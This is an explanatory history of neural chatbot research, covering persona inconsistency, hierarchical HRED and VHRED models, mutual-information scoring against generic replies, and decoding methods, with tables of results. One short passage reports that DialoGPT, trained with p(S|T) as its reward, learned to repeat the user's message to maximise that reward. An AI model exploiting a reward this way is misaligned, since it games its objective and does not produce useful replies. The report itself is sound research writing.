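Sordoni and colleagues had already noticed that their Twitter system contradicted itself, but Vinyals and Le appear to have been the first to describe this fault in a neural chatbot as a lack of personality. A Microsoft group later collected a table of such contradictions from a model trained on Twitter.

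One cause is that the model received only the latest question as input, so it had no record of its first answer when it answered the second question. Longer inputs would help, but the help desk model's questions about Windows show that they are not always enough.

The other cause is the training data. Subtitles contain the lines of many thousands of characters, and the network learns from all of them without being told who is speaking. Suppose that 3% of the characters who answer "what is your job?" are lawyers and 2% are doctors, that the figures are reversed for "what do you do?", and that every other answer is rarer. A model that matched these proportions perfectly would answer "lawyer" to the first question and "doctor" to the second under greedy search. This model would be optimal by the standard of maximum likelihood, so training on more subtitles with the same proportions would not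 remove the contradiction.

Consistent answers in a short conversation can therefore be partly luck. In another sample, the subtitle model answered that its name was Julia, that it was born on 20 July 1977, and that it was a woman. These answers are consistent, but the model generated each one separately, from a question that contained none of the others.

Cleverbot had the same weakness for a similar reason, since its replies come from millions of different users. When asked the same two questions about work, it said first that it worked in mental health and then that it had no job. Existor acknowledges that Cleverbot "forgets names and preferences". The help desk data made consistency easier because the specialists in the chats all had the same job. In the sample sessions, the model mostly kept to the specialist's role.

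Vinyals and Le thought the training objective was wrong for conversation. People usually talk to exchange information over many turns, while the model learns only to predict the next step. A help desk model, for example, is trained to predict the specialist's next words, whether or not they help solve the problem. They also noted that the design has nothing to ensure consistency or supply general knowledge about the world. Among the model's many limitations, they singled out the lack of a coherent personality as an obstacle to passing the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Csáky (2019) later argued more broadly, in *Deep Learning Based Chatbot Models*, that a person's reply depends on things outside the message, such as character and mood, and that chatbot models took too little of this into account.

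### The press and the "testy" machine

Newspapers reported the conversation about morality within days. A Wall Street Journal story, later republished by Fox News as *Artificial Intelligence machine gets testy with programmer* (2016), described the program as becoming "exasperated" and "lashing out" at the person questioning it. In The Independent, Griffin's *Google AI robot answers the meaning of life* (2015) called the system a "super-intelligent robot", but also reported that it had claimed to be both a lawyer and a doctor.

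Gizmodo's *No, an AI Did Not Just “Lash Out” at Its Human Programmer* objected that the Journal had shortened the exchange, and printed it in full to show how incoherent it was. The article also incorrectly claimed that the chatbot was simply pulling lines from film scripts. The decoder generates replies word by word and can produce sentences that appear in no film.

A stronger reason to reject the story is that the subtitle model received only the latest line, so it had no information that anyone had asked about morality before. Its irritable tone could not have built up over the conversation, and it would have given each curt reply even if the tester had started with that line. In CIO's *Google's A.I. system gets its snark from humans* (2015), Alan W Black, a professor of language technology at Carnegie Mellon University, attributed the tone to the training data. He guessed that the data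 came from internet forums, where many people are snarky, and said the machine would reproduce that manner without any idea that it was "being sassy".

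## Hierarchical models that keep track of several turns

Google's subtitle model received only the latest line of a conversation. The simplest way to supply the earlier lines is to join all the turns so far into one long input, as Google did for its help-desk model. The encoder then has to fit the whole conversation into a state of the same size. Because it updates that state at every word, information from the first turn may be lost before it can affect the reply.

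### HRED: a network for words and a network for turns

The hierarchical recurrent encoder-decoder (HRED) shortens that path. Sordoni, Bengio and colleagues designed it for web search, to predict a user's next query from the earlier ones (*A Hierarchical Recurrent Encoder-Decoder for Generative Context-Aware Query Suggestion*, July 2015). That same month, Iulian Serban and four colleagues in Montreal, including Sordoni, applied it to conversation in *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models*.

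HRED has three recurrent networks, all made of GRUs. The encoder reads one utterance at a time, and its final state is that utterance's vector, u(m). The context network takes one step per utterance:

c(m) = GRU( c(m−1), u(m) )

The decoder then writes utterance m+1 word by word, with c(m) as its only information about the conversation so far.

In one exchange from the test data, a film character says "yeah, okay" and another answers "well, i guess i'll be going now". The encoder reads the first line and produces u(1), which the context network turns into c(1). The encoder then starts again on the second line with the same weights and produces u(2). The context network combines u(2) with c(1) to make c(2), and the decoder generates the third line from c(2). The most probable line the search found was "i'll see you tomorrow", while the actual line in the script is "yeah".

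In HRED, the content of the first line passes through one update when the network reads the second line, rather than the ten or so it would pass through if both lines were one long input, with an update for each word and punctuation mark. During training, the error signal travels back along the same short path, so it is less likely to fade. The Montreal group also hoped the context state would come to represent the topics and concepts the two speakers share.

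Each utterance has to fit into a single vector, which is a drawback for long utterances because the encoder's last state may lose the beginning. The group therefore also tried a bidirectional encoder, which reads each utterance forwards and backwards and combines the results.

### MovieTriples and the value of pretraining

The group made MovieTriples from film scripts. Each example has three turns, in which A speaks, B answers and A speaks again. The training set has 196,308 triples from 484 films. The validation and test sets each have about 24,000 triples from a separate set of 65 films. Unlike Google's subtitle data, the triples distinguish between speakers, and a marker shows where one person's speech continues after a break.

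The vocabulary was only 10,000 words. Placeholders replaced all names and numbers, so a model trained on this data alone could not have given its own name.

Because the dataset was small, the researchers tried two ways to improve on random starting weights. In one, they used word vectors that the program Word2Vec had learned from about 100 billion words of news. In the other, they trained the whole network first on SubTle, a set of 5.5 million question-and-answer pairs from film subtitles, and then on MovieTriples.

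Word error is the share of words for which the model's top guess was wrong. The table shows only the best of the four n-gram models the group tried, and the group reported no word error for any of them. The plain recurrent network reads the turns as one sequence, and DCGM-I is the Microsoft network that combines earlier words into a single bag of words.

| Model | Perplexity, all turns | Perplexity, third turn | Word error, all turns |
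|---|---|---|---|
| Best n-gram model | 53.30 | 53.34 | – |
| Plain recurrent | 35.63 | 35.30 | 66.34% |
| DCGM-I | 36.10 | 36.14 | 66.44% |
| HRED | 36.59 | 36.26 | 66.32% |
| HRED + Word2Vec | 33.95 | 33.62 | 66.06% |
| Plain recurrent + SubTle | 27.09 | 26.67 | 64.10% |
| HRED + SubTle | 27.14 | 26.60 | 64.10% |
| Bidirectional HRED + SubTle | 26.81 | 26.31 | 63.93% |

Pretraining on SubTle helped most, lowering HRED's perplexity by about 9.5 points, compared with 2.6 from the word vectors. The pretrained HRED was also a larger network, but preliminary tests had shown little benefit from a bigger context state, so most of the gain probably came from the data. The hierarchy itself made almost no difference, as HRED was slightly worse than the plain network before pretraining and about equal to it afterwards. The bidirectional version was only about 0.3 points better.

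The group expected the hierarchy to matter more with more data and longer conversations. That is plausible, since a plain network can handle three short turns fairly easily, but these results don't show it. Pretraining on the SubTle pairs helped most, but each pair has only two turns, so none of them shows a reply that depends on anything before the turn it answers.

When the researchers used beam search to find the most probable third line, most of the replies were generic, such as "I don't know" or "I'm sorry", and the plain network had the same problem. When they instead sampled words from the model's probabilities, the replies contained many topic-specific words and often seemed to stay on the subject. The researchers gave no counts for either observation.

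### The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus

Longer conversations were scarce. In *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus*, Lowe, Pow and colleagues (2015) extracted about 930,000 from the public chat rooms where users of Ubuntu, a version of Linux, help one another. Each conversation has at least three turns, with an average of 7.7, and together they contain about 100 million words.

Many conversations run through such a room at once, so the researchers had to separate them. Users usually begin a message with the name of the person they are addressing. The program compared the first word of each message with a list of recent usernames, ignoring names that are also very common English words. For each first response, it searched back up to three minutes for the question, then collected the messages between those two people. If several people answered a question, the question appears in several conversations.

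Lowe and colleagues tested how often a model could pick the true next message out of ten. An LSTM network was right 60.4% of the time, an ungated recurrent network 40.3%, and word matching that gave more weight to rare words 41.0%. They attributed the ungated network's poor result to its limited ability to use long contexts.

### VHRED: deciding the content before the words

In *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues* (May 2016), the Montreal researchers Serban, Sordoni and colleagues proposed a different explanation for HRED's weak replies. They pointed out that HRED's only random choice is which word comes next. Each word has to fit the words just before it but is only loosely tied to the rest of the reply, so training favours local fluency over an overall direction.

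VHRED, the latent-variable version of HRED, adds a random choice for each reply. A small network uses the context state to set the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and the system draws one vector z from it. The decoder uses z and the context state throughout the reply. This vector is meant to determine properties such as topic or sentiment before the decoder writes the first word.

Training is harder because the data contains replies but no values of z, and the exact probability of a reply would be an average over every possible z. VHRED instead maximises a quantity that can never exceed the true log probability, called a variational lower bound:

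log p(reply | context) ≥ average of log p(reply | z, context) − KL( Q ‖ P )

P is the distribution of z given only the context, which the system uses when it chats. Q comes from a second network, used only in training, that also receives the recorded reply. The average is over values of z drawn from Q, so the first term rewards a z that helps the decoder reproduce the reply. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P. This term penalises information in z that the system could not have obtained from the context.

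If Q and P are identical, the penalty is zero and z carries no information about the particular reply. Training can easily reach this solution because the decoder receives the real previous words during training and can predict the next one fairly well without z. To counter this, Serban and colleagues removed 25% of the words from the decoder's input and gradually raised the weight of the penalty from zero.

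In *A Hierarchical Latent Structure for Variational Conversation Modeling*, Park, Cho and Kim (2018) found that these tricks were not enough. The KL term still shrank towards zero during training, so they had to stop early to keep z in use. On Ubuntu data, VHRED without word removal had an average loss of 3.767 per word, of which the KL term was only 0.113. HRED's loss was 3.766, so z did not improve the fit. Park and colleagues blamed both the decoder's power and the data, in which a given context rarely occurs with more than a few replies, so the network can memorise the pairing without using z.

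VHRED also draws a new vector z for every reply, so z cannot keep a character consistent through a conversation. Park and colleagues added a second vector that stays fixed for the whole conversation. When they moved it gradually from one random value to another, the opening line of the generated exchange changed from "nice to meet you" to "get out of here!!!"

### What human judges preferred

Serban and colleagues tested VHRED on Twitter conversations with paid online workers, who made 5,363 judgements, each comparing two replies to the same conversation. Short contexts had at least 20 words or punctuation marks, and long ones at least 80. The retrieval system in this test was the word-matching method from the Ubuntu study.

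| Opponent | Context | VHRED preferred | Opponent preferred | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM | Short | 32.3% | 42.5% | 25.2% |
| Plain LSTM | Long | 41.9% | 36.8% | 21.3% |
| HRED | Short | 42.0% | 31.9% | 26.2% |
| HRED | Long | 41.5% | 29.4% | 29.1% |
| Retrieval | Short | 51.6% | 17.9% | 30.4% |
| Retrieval | Long | 47.9% | 11.7% | 40.3% |

VHRED clearly beat HRED, but the plain LSTM beat VHRED on short contexts. The workers never compared HRED with the LSTM directly, but HRED would probably have lost to it, since VHRED did better against HRED than against the LSTM on both short and long contexts.

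Serban and colleagues attributed the LSTM's win to its safe, generic replies, which suit many contexts. In one example, about a maths teacher, the LSTM answered "lol" while VHRED produced "i need to go to the gym and get my hair done lol". But the overall differences on Twitter were small. Replies averaged 11.2 words for the LSTM, 11.6 for HRED and 12.3 for VHRED, compared with 20.6 for people. The test also left out any pair with a reply under five words, which would have removed the shortest generic replies.

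There was no such test on Ubuntu, because few online workers have the technical knowledge to judge the answers. A month later, in *Multiresolution Recurrent Neural Networks*, Serban, Klinger and colleagues (2016) had five people rate Ubuntu replies in the laboratory, but did not include VHRED. On a scale from 0 to 4, HRED scored 2.98 for fluency and only 1.01 for relevance. A model that generated a list of nouns and then wrote a reply from it scored 3.48 and 1.32. VHRED received only automatic scores for how well its technical words matched those in the real reply. On technical verbs it scored 4.6 out of 100, against 4.3 for HRED and 1.2 for the LSTM.

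### Whether the models used earlier turns

A model can receive the whole conversation and still make little use of it. Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* by damaging the conversation history given to trained models and measuring how much worse the models became at predicting the real reply. They tried ten kinds of damage on four datasets. The table gives some of the results for DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations.

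| Change to the history | LSTM | LSTM with attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (perplexity) | 32.90 | 29.65 | 28.73 |
| Only the last turn kept | +1.70 | +4.76 | +3.28 |
| First turn removed | +0.13 | +0.32 | +0.27 |
| Last turn removed | +5.08 | +4.84 | +2.43 |
| Order of turns reversed | +4.04 | +3.31 | +1.25 |
| Words shuffled within each turn | +3.37 | +2.82 | +0.15 |

Removing everything before the last turn raised the plain LSTM's perplexity by less than two points. Even removing the message that the reply was answering raised it by only about five. The LSTM with attention gave the same reply to a shop scene, "How much is it?", before and after the words in every turn were shuffled.

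Perplexity may understate how much of the conversation the models used, because many words in a reply, such as "the" or a full stop, are just as easy to predict whatever was said earlier. The recurrent models were also more sensitive to the conversation history on other data. On one set of casual chats, reversing the order of the turns raised the plain LSTM's perplexity from 43 to 56, though reversal also moves the latest message to the start of the input, farthest from the reply.

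Sankar and colleagues did not test HRED, but *Which Kind Is Better in Open-domain Multi-turn Dialog* (Lan, Wei and colleagues, 2020) tested a version with attention over whole utterances. It measured the damage with a trained scorer of reply quality instead of perplexity. HRED's score fell by 5.8 points on DailyDialog, compared with 7.5 points for the best model that read all turns as one input. On three other datasets, the two drops were within half a point of each other. A second scorer gave mixed results, so there was no clear sign that the hierarchy made better use of the history.

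Attention over the individual words of earlier turns helped more. On the first scorer, it made HRED more sensitive to damage on all four datasets and raised its quality on DailyDialog from 58.8 to 66.4, above the best single-input model's 64.2. In one example, the history described a man by a wall and "another man" walking up. When asked how many people were in the video, HRED and the single-input model answered one, and only HRED with word-level attention answered two. This is consistent with the weakness of compressing each utterance into one vector, although Lan and colleagues used no human judges.

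Other comparisons gave conflicting results on whether the hierarchy helps. *A Survey on Dialogue Systems* (2017) cites a systematic study in which hierarchical networks generally outperformed non-hierarchical ones. Piccini and Spanakis (2019), in *Exploring the context of recurrent neural network based conversational agents*, found that HRED brought relevant context into its replies but was 35–40% worse than a plain encoder-decoder at producing grammatical and meaningful ones.

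A model can also use the words of earlier turns without using their meaning. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, edited the Ubuntu conversations given to a VHRED with attention. When they negated a verb in every utterance, or replaced a word with its opposite ("install" with "uninstall"), the replies changed somewhat but matched the original human answer as well as before. Paraphrases that roughly kept the meaning lowered the score for technical verbs from 5.9 to 4.3. A chatbot with this weakness could contradict its own earlier answer even with that answer in the input, since "I'm a doctor" and "I'm not a doctor" differ by a single word.

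## Microsoft's mutual-information remedy for generic replies

Bland replies had turned up in samples from several of the early systems. In October 2015, Jiwei Li of Stanford and four co-authors measured how common such replies were. The co-authors had all worked with Sordoni on Microsoft's Twitter system. The group trained a sequence-to-sequence model on film subtitles, where 0.45% of the sentences contained the words "I don't know". In the model's output, 32% of replies were one of four stock sentences: "Oh my god", "I don't think that is a good idea", "I don't know" and "I don't know what you are talking about".

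The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, since two of the four sentences don't contain "I don't know", but that doesn't explain such a wide gap. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (2019) reports similar repetition on several datasets, where the most frequent reply alone made up about 30% of a model's output.

### Why the most probable reply is generic

Suppose 100 people answer the question "What are you doing?" Ten of them write "nothing much", and each of the other 90 writes something that nobody else does, such as "repainting my bike". A model that learned these proportions perfectly would give "nothing much" a probability of 0.10 and every other reply 0.01. A search for the most probable reply would return "nothing much" every time, although 90% of the people gave a more specific answer.

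The model in this example has learned nothing false about people, but always taking its top reply distorts the output by turning a share of 10% into 100%. Li's later dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse*, explains that dull replies resemble one another, while each interesting one is different in its own way.

The subtitle model's N-best lists fit this account. For "What is your name?", the top entries were "I don't know.", "I don't know!", "I don't know, sir." and "Oh, my god!" "My name is Robert." and "My name is John." ranked much lower. Most film characters who answer this question presumably give a name, but the names differ, so each gets only a small share of the probability. The average log probability per word was −0.91 for "I don't know." and −1.55 for "My name is Robert.", or typical word probabilities of about 0.40 and 0.21.

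Although the better replies were already in the list, deleting the bad ones by rule does not work, as Li shows in the lecture slides *Neural Dialogue Generation*. A rule against "I don't know" also has to cover every variation in punctuation, and then "I have no idea", "I don't have a clue", "How should I know?" and endless other phrasings.

### Scoring a reply against its message

Li and colleagues instead changed the score that decides which reply wins. Write S for the message (the source) and T for the reply (the target). An ordinary sequence-to-sequence system looks for the T with the highest log p(T|S). The new score is the mutual information of the pair:

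log [ p(S,T) / ( p(S) · p(T) ) ]

Here p(S,T) is the probability that this message and this reply occur together, and p(S) · p(T) is what that probability would be if the two were unrelated. The score is zero for an unrelated pair and positive for a pair that occurs together more often than by chance. Speech recognition researchers had used maximum mutual information (MMI) as a training criterion since the 1980s.

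Because p(S,T) equals p(S) · p(T|S), the p(S) cancels and leaves

log p(T|S) − log p(T)

A reply therefore loses points for being common in general. Li and colleagues added a weight λ to control the size of the penalty:

log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

With λ at 0, this is the ordinary score. They called this form MMI-antiLM (antiLM for short) because the score subtracts a language model's estimate, p(T). A language model here is a network that estimates the probability of a sentence without seeing any message.

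Bayes' theorem gives another way to write the same quantity. It states that

log p(T) = log p(T|S) + log p(S) − log p(S|T)

Putting this into the antiLM score produces

(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T) − λ log p(S)

The last term is the same for every possible reply to a given message, so it can't affect the ranking and drops out. What remains is MMI-bidi ("bidirectional", or bidi for short):

(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T)

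The new term, p(S|T), is the probability of the message given the reply. It is low for "I don't know", which could answer almost any question and so reveals little about which one was asked. As Gao and colleagues point out, mutual information is symmetric in message and reply, so maximizing it does not favor replies blander than those in the training data.

### An example with invented numbers

The following numbers are made up, but they show how the ranking of two replies to "What is your name?" can change. All logarithms are natural.

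| | "I don't know" | "My name is Robert" |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability given the question | −3.6 | −7.9 |
| Log probability in general | −4.5 | −14 |
| antiLM score with λ = 0 | −3.6 | −7.9 |
| antiLM score with λ = 0.3 | −2.25 | −3.7 |
| antiLM score with λ = 0.5 | −1.35 | −0.9 |

"I don't know" scores higher until λ reaches about 0.45, where −3.6 + 4.5λ = −7.9 + 14λ. Above that, "My name is Robert" scores higher because it depends far more on the question. Given the question, it is about 450 times as probable as it is in general, while "I don't know" is about two and a half times as probable.

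For the bidi score, suppose also that the question has a log probability of −8. Bayes' theorem then gives log p(S|T) as −7.1 for "I don't know" and −1.9 for "My name is Robert". Given only the reply, the probability that this was the question is therefore about 0.0008 in the first case and 0.15 in the second. With λ at 0.5, the bidi scores are −5.35 and −4.9, so "My name is Robert" scores higher by 0.45, the same margin as under antiLM.

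The margins match because the invented numbers satisfy Bayes' theorem. Probabilities from separately trained networks don't satisfy it exactly, because each network makes its own errors. Li and colleagues also had to apply the two scores in different ways, so antiLM and bidi produced different replies in practice.

### Making the scores usable

AntiLM rewards any sentence that is rare in general, and ungrammatical sentences are very rare. In theory, the p(T|S) term should penalize bad grammar by more than this reward as long as λ is below 1. In practice, Li and colleagues found that some ungrammatical replies still scored highest.

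Their fix was to penalise only the first few words. If k is the number of words to penalise and t₁, t₂, … are the words of the reply, the score becomes

log p(T|S) − λ [ log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁) ]

After word k, the decoder works as an ordinary sequence-to-sequence model. The opening matters most for variety because it largely determines the rest. For example, a reply that starts with "I don't" can continue in only a few ways, and one that starts with "My name" will probably end in a name. The grammatical errors tended to come late in long sentences, where the message has less influence on the decoder. A penalty that faded gradually worked no better than one that stopped at word k.

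Bidi has a different problem, because the system can't calculate p(S|T) until a reply is complete, and it can't complete every possible reply to find the best one. Li and colleagues therefore generated an N-best list with an ordinary beam search, using a beam of 200, and re-ranked it. They calculated p(S|T) with a second network of the same design, trained on the same pairs with messages and replies swapped. Since the candidates come from the ordinary model, they are usually grammatical.

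However, re-ranking can only promote a reply that is already in the list, and the candidates are often nearly identical, as the variants of "I don't know" show. *Learning to Decode for Future Success* (2017) notes that re-ranking at the end of the search sometimes comes too late to have much effect. In the dissertation, Li describes a beam search that keeps more varied candidates by penalizing each extension of a partial sentence according to its rank among that sentence's extensions. Suppose the search holds the partial sentences "he" and "it", and can extend each with "is" or "has". Even if "he has" is more probable than "it is", it takes a larger penalty because it ranks second among the extensions of "he", while "it is" ranks first among those of "it". This can keep "it is" in the beam.

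Li and colleagues also added a tunable amount per word to both scores to offset the advantage of short replies. They capped replies at 20 words and chose the weights that gave the best BLEU on a separate set of conversations.

The Microsoft team applied MMI only when choosing replies. They trained the networks by ordinary maximum likelihood, partly because training directly on mutual information is difficult and partly because every new value of λ would have required retraining from scratch. The underlying model still gave "I don't know" a high probability.

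### Results on Twitter and film subtitles

For its Twitter experiments, the group used the test conversations that Sordoni and colleagues had selected. The networks took the previous tweet and the message as one input.

| System | BLEU | distinct-1 | distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence, beam of 200 | 4.31 | .023 | .107 |
| Sequence-to-sequence, greedy search | 4.51 | .032 | .148 |
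| antiLM | 4.86 | .033 | .175 |
| bidi | 5.22 | .051 | .270 |
| Phrase-based translation | 3.60 | .098 | .351 |
| Translation re-ranked by a neural network | 4.44 | .101 | .358 |

Bidi scored 21% higher on BLEU than the baseline, which used a beam of 200, and its distinct-2 score was two and a half times as high. Greedy search also beat the wide beam on both BLEU and variety. Li and colleagues attribute greedy search's extra variety to search errors, meaning that it sometimes misses the most probable reply. This supports their diagnosis, because missing that reply should help only if it is the wrong one to look for.

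Part of the BLEU gain may have come from the length term, since BLEU penalises output that is too short and the baseline appears to have had no tuned length term. The test set also gave the new scores an advantage, because raters had chosen its conversations partly for interest. The gain could have been smaller on a random sample of Twitter, where more of the real replies are dull.

The group tested the subtitle models on 2,000 pairs of lines from film scripts, which name the speakers. Both lines in each pair had between 6 and 18 words. A plain "I don't know" is too short to be the correct reply in any of these pairs, so this test also put the baseline at a disadvantage.

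BLEU rose from 1.28 to 1.74 with antiLM, a gain of 36%, and to 1.44 with bidi. The paper gives the bidi gain as 28.2%, but a rise from 1.28 to 1.44 is only 12.5%. It also gives a 407% rise in distinct-2 for antiLM, while Li's slides give 385%.

Li and colleagues attributed bidi's weaker result to the N-best lists, which they said remained too conservative on subtitles for re-ranking to help much. The dissertation casts doubt on this explanation because its table for the subtitle experiment reverses the order of the two MMI scores, with a BLEU of 7.16 for the baseline, 7.60 for antiLM and 8.26 for bidi. The text doesn't explain the change. MMI beats the baseline in both versions, but it remains unclear which form works better on film dialogue.

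### What distinct-1 and distinct-2 measure

Li and colleagues measured the variety of the generated replies with two scores. Distinct-1 is the number of different words in all the replies divided by the total number of words, and distinct-2 counts different word pairs instead. They did not use perplexity, because a method designed to steer away from the model's most probable replies would not be expected to improve it.

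For example, suppose a system replies "I don't know" twice and "My name is Robert" once. The replies contain ten words, seven of them different, so distinct-1 is 0.7. They contain five different pairs of adjacent words, so distinct-2 is 0.5. Neither score takes the messages into account, so a system that produced random words would score highly.

These scores became the standard measure of diversity in dialogue research, according to *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022). Decades earlier, psychologists had used the same ratio to study the speech of children with communication disorders, and had found that it falls as a speaker talks more, because every extra word adds to the total but only a new word adds to the number of different words. Liu and colleagues found the same flaw with generated text, where longer replies get lower scores even if the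 choice of words is no less varied.

They proposed dividing the number of different words by the number one would expect if every word in the vocabulary were equally likely:

V · [ 1 − ( (V − 1) / V )ᶜ ]

where V is the size of the vocabulary and C is the total number of words. Across ten methods of generating everyday dialogue, the rank correlation with human judgements of diversity rose from 0.42 to 0.62. On film subtitles, it rose only from 0.62 to 0.65.

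This flaw probably doesn't explain the results for MMI. The length term likely made replies longer, which would have lowered their distinct scores, so the true gain in variety would be larger than the table shows.

### What the judges preferred

For 1,000 of the Twitter conversations, five online workers compared bidi's reply with another system's and chose the better one or declared a tie. Li and colleagues report that bidi had an average gain of 0.11 over the baseline with a beam of 200 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14) and 0.08 over greedy search (0.04 to 0.11). If a win counts as one point and a loss as minus one, a gain of 0.11 means that bidi won 11 more comparisons in every hundred than it lost.

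That is a modest lead, and the instructions helped to produce it, because Li and colleagues told the workers to prefer replies specific to the conversation over generic ones. The test therefore shows that people could see the difference MMI was meant to make, but it is weaker evidence that they would have preferred the replies without that instruction. In a separate test, workers gave bidi's replies an average of 3.84 out of 5 for overall quality, but they did not rate the baseline's replies on that scale.

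Bidi's gain over the re-ranked translations was much larger, at 0.28. If these gains roughly add up, people would also have preferred the plain sequence-to-sequence model to the re-ranked translations, even though the translations scored higher on both BLEU and distinct-2. Beyond a certain point, more variety evidently did not help when the replies made less sense.

The paper's randomly chosen samples show both the benefit and the limits of MMI. Asked "How much time do you have here?", the subtitle baseline answered "I don't know", while antiLM answered "Not long enough. Sorry, sir." But antiLM replied to "I'm losing my grip" with "I'm the only one in the world", which is less generic but not clearly relevant. When someone on Twitter asked how long it took to learn a drill, bidi replied "Like 2 weeks ago!!", which is on topic but doesn't answer the question. For simple messages such as "How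 are you doing?", the baseline's replies were already reasonable, and MMI changed little.

### Mutual information after 2015

Later researchers tried to build mutual information into training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016) describes a model that generates a complete reply, receives the reply's mutual-information score as a reward, and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. This avoids the problem of scoring unfinished sentences.

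A stronger network can exploit such a reward. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, trained a transformer on 147 million exchanges from Reddit and then tried to train it further using only p(S|T) as the reward. The model soon learned to repeat the user's message, which maximizes the reward because no other reply makes the message easier to guess. The p(T|S) term in the bidi score guards against this because people seldom reply by repeating what they have just heard.

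Zhang and colleagues had more success with re-ranking. Their system generated 16 replies, choosing each word at random from the more probable ones, and kept the reply that made the message easiest to predict. Distinct-2 rose from 0.26 with greedy search to 0.46, while BLEU fell from 4.56 to 3.94. Judges may even have preferred these replies to the human ones, perhaps because many of the real Reddit replies were eccentric or referred to memes the judges didn't know.

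By then, though, ordinary beam search scored better than re-ranking on both automatic measures, with a distinct-2 of 0.49 and a BLEU of 7.92. In 2015, a wide beam had produced the least varied replies. The model and the data had changed since then, and Zhang and colleagues had removed many bland replies before training, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference.

The subtraction used in antiLM has also been applied outside chatbots. *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) applies it word by word when summarising documents, and uses the model's uncertainty to decide when to apply it. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to counter dull wording in current language models. The method runs the model once with an almost empty input to estimate how probable each word is in general, then lowers the scores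 of words that are common everywhere. Together with a penalty on repetition, this made generated text more varied and coherent.

### Specific answers from no one in particular

Generic replies had partly hidden the early chatbots' other fault, their inconsistency. A system that answers "I don't know" to every question about itself never contradicts itself. Once MMI ranks such answers lower, the system has to choose among specific ones, which can contradict each other.

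The antiLM candidates that Li and colleagues print for "What is your name?" are "Blue!", "Peter.", "Tyler.", "Daniel.", "My name is John." and "My name is Robert." Those for "How old are you?" range from "Five." to "Twenty-eight." and include "Long." The score favours a name over an evasion because names depend on the question. It can't consistently favour one name, since neither p(T|S) nor p(T) contains any information about who is speaking. Li and colleagues listed the user's and the system's personas among the factors they left for future work.

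## Competing explanations of why the replies were generic

Li and colleagues blamed generic replies on the practice of choosing a reply only by its probability given the message. Other researchers blamed the search for a single best reply, the training data, the practice of training on one reply at a time, or the lack of information about the speaker. More than one of these explanations can be true.

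### Searching for the best reply or sampling

A system can sample a reply, drawing each word at random according to its probability, instead of searching for the most probable one. In the earlier example of the 100 people, sampling from a perfect model would give "nothing much" only 10% of the time. Li and colleagues mentioned sampling in a footnote but argued that "we ought to find a proper objective and optimize it exactly" instead of adding noise to an inadequate one. That objection is weaker if the model's probabilities are accurate, because sampling would then reproduce the variety of human replies.

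*Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (Kulikov et al., 2018) compared three search methods on one trained network, an LSTM with attention. The methods were greedy search, a beam search that kept five partial replies, and an "iterative" beam search that ran 15 beam searches and steered each one away from what the earlier ones had explored. People had about 50 conversations with each version, each lasting at least five turns, and rated every conversation from 1 to 4. The researchers then adjusted the ratings for how harsh or generous each rater was.

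| Source of replies | Average log probability | Adjusted rating | distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | −9.66 | 2.30 | 0.61 |
| Beam search | −7.26 | 2.70 | 0.69 |
| Iterative beam search | −5.95 | 2.67 | 0.68 |
| People | −42.95 | 3.37 | 0.85 |

Greedy search gave the least varied replies here, whereas on Twitter it had given more varied ones than a beam of 200. The beam here was much narrower, which may explain some of the difference. Both beam searches also discarded candidates that repeated a sequence of words. Greedy search had no such rule and produced "I love hiking, I love hiking, I love hiking." Kulikov and Miller credited the search algorithm alone for the better ratings, but the rule against repetition probably helped.

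The iterative search produced more varied candidates than the ordinary beam search, but this did not help while both systems still picked the most probable candidate. In one example, 12 of the ordinary search's 15 candidates began with "do you like animals", while the iterative search found candidates about food, hobbies and hair colour. Across all conversations, distinct-2 for the candidates was 0.41 with the iterative search and 0.12 with the ordinary one. However, the replies the two systems chose were equally varied and about equally well liked.

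The network also assigned human replies a far lower probability than its own. Length could account for part of the gap, since each extra word lowers a reply's total probability. Kulikov and Miller concluded that better models should give human replies a higher probability. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, suggested instead that people rarely use the most probable words because they avoid stating the obvious. On this view, a larger model trained the same way would still produce dull text if its output were chosen by searching for the most probable text.

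They tested this on GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI language model with 762 million parameters, which continued the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens (words or parts of words). They also proposed nucleus sampling. At each step, this method keeps the smallest set of most probable next words whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to add up to one, and samples from them. If p is 0.9 and the top three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, it keeps those three and drops the thousands of others that share the remaining 0.05. Sampling from the full vocabulary would pick one of those others about once in 20 words, or ten times in 200, and a single odd word can derail the text. Top-k sampling, an older method, keeps a fixed number of words no matter how the probabilities are spread.

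Perplexity in the next table measures how predictable the finished text was to the model, so a score far below that of human text means the text was too predictable. A passage counts as a loop if it ends with the same phrase at least three times in a row. HUSE combines human ratings with the model's probabilities, and a higher score means the text is harder to tell from human writing.

| Source of text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop | HUSE |
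|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search (16 partial texts) | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Sampling from all words | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Top-k sampling, 40 words | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k sampling, 640 words | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

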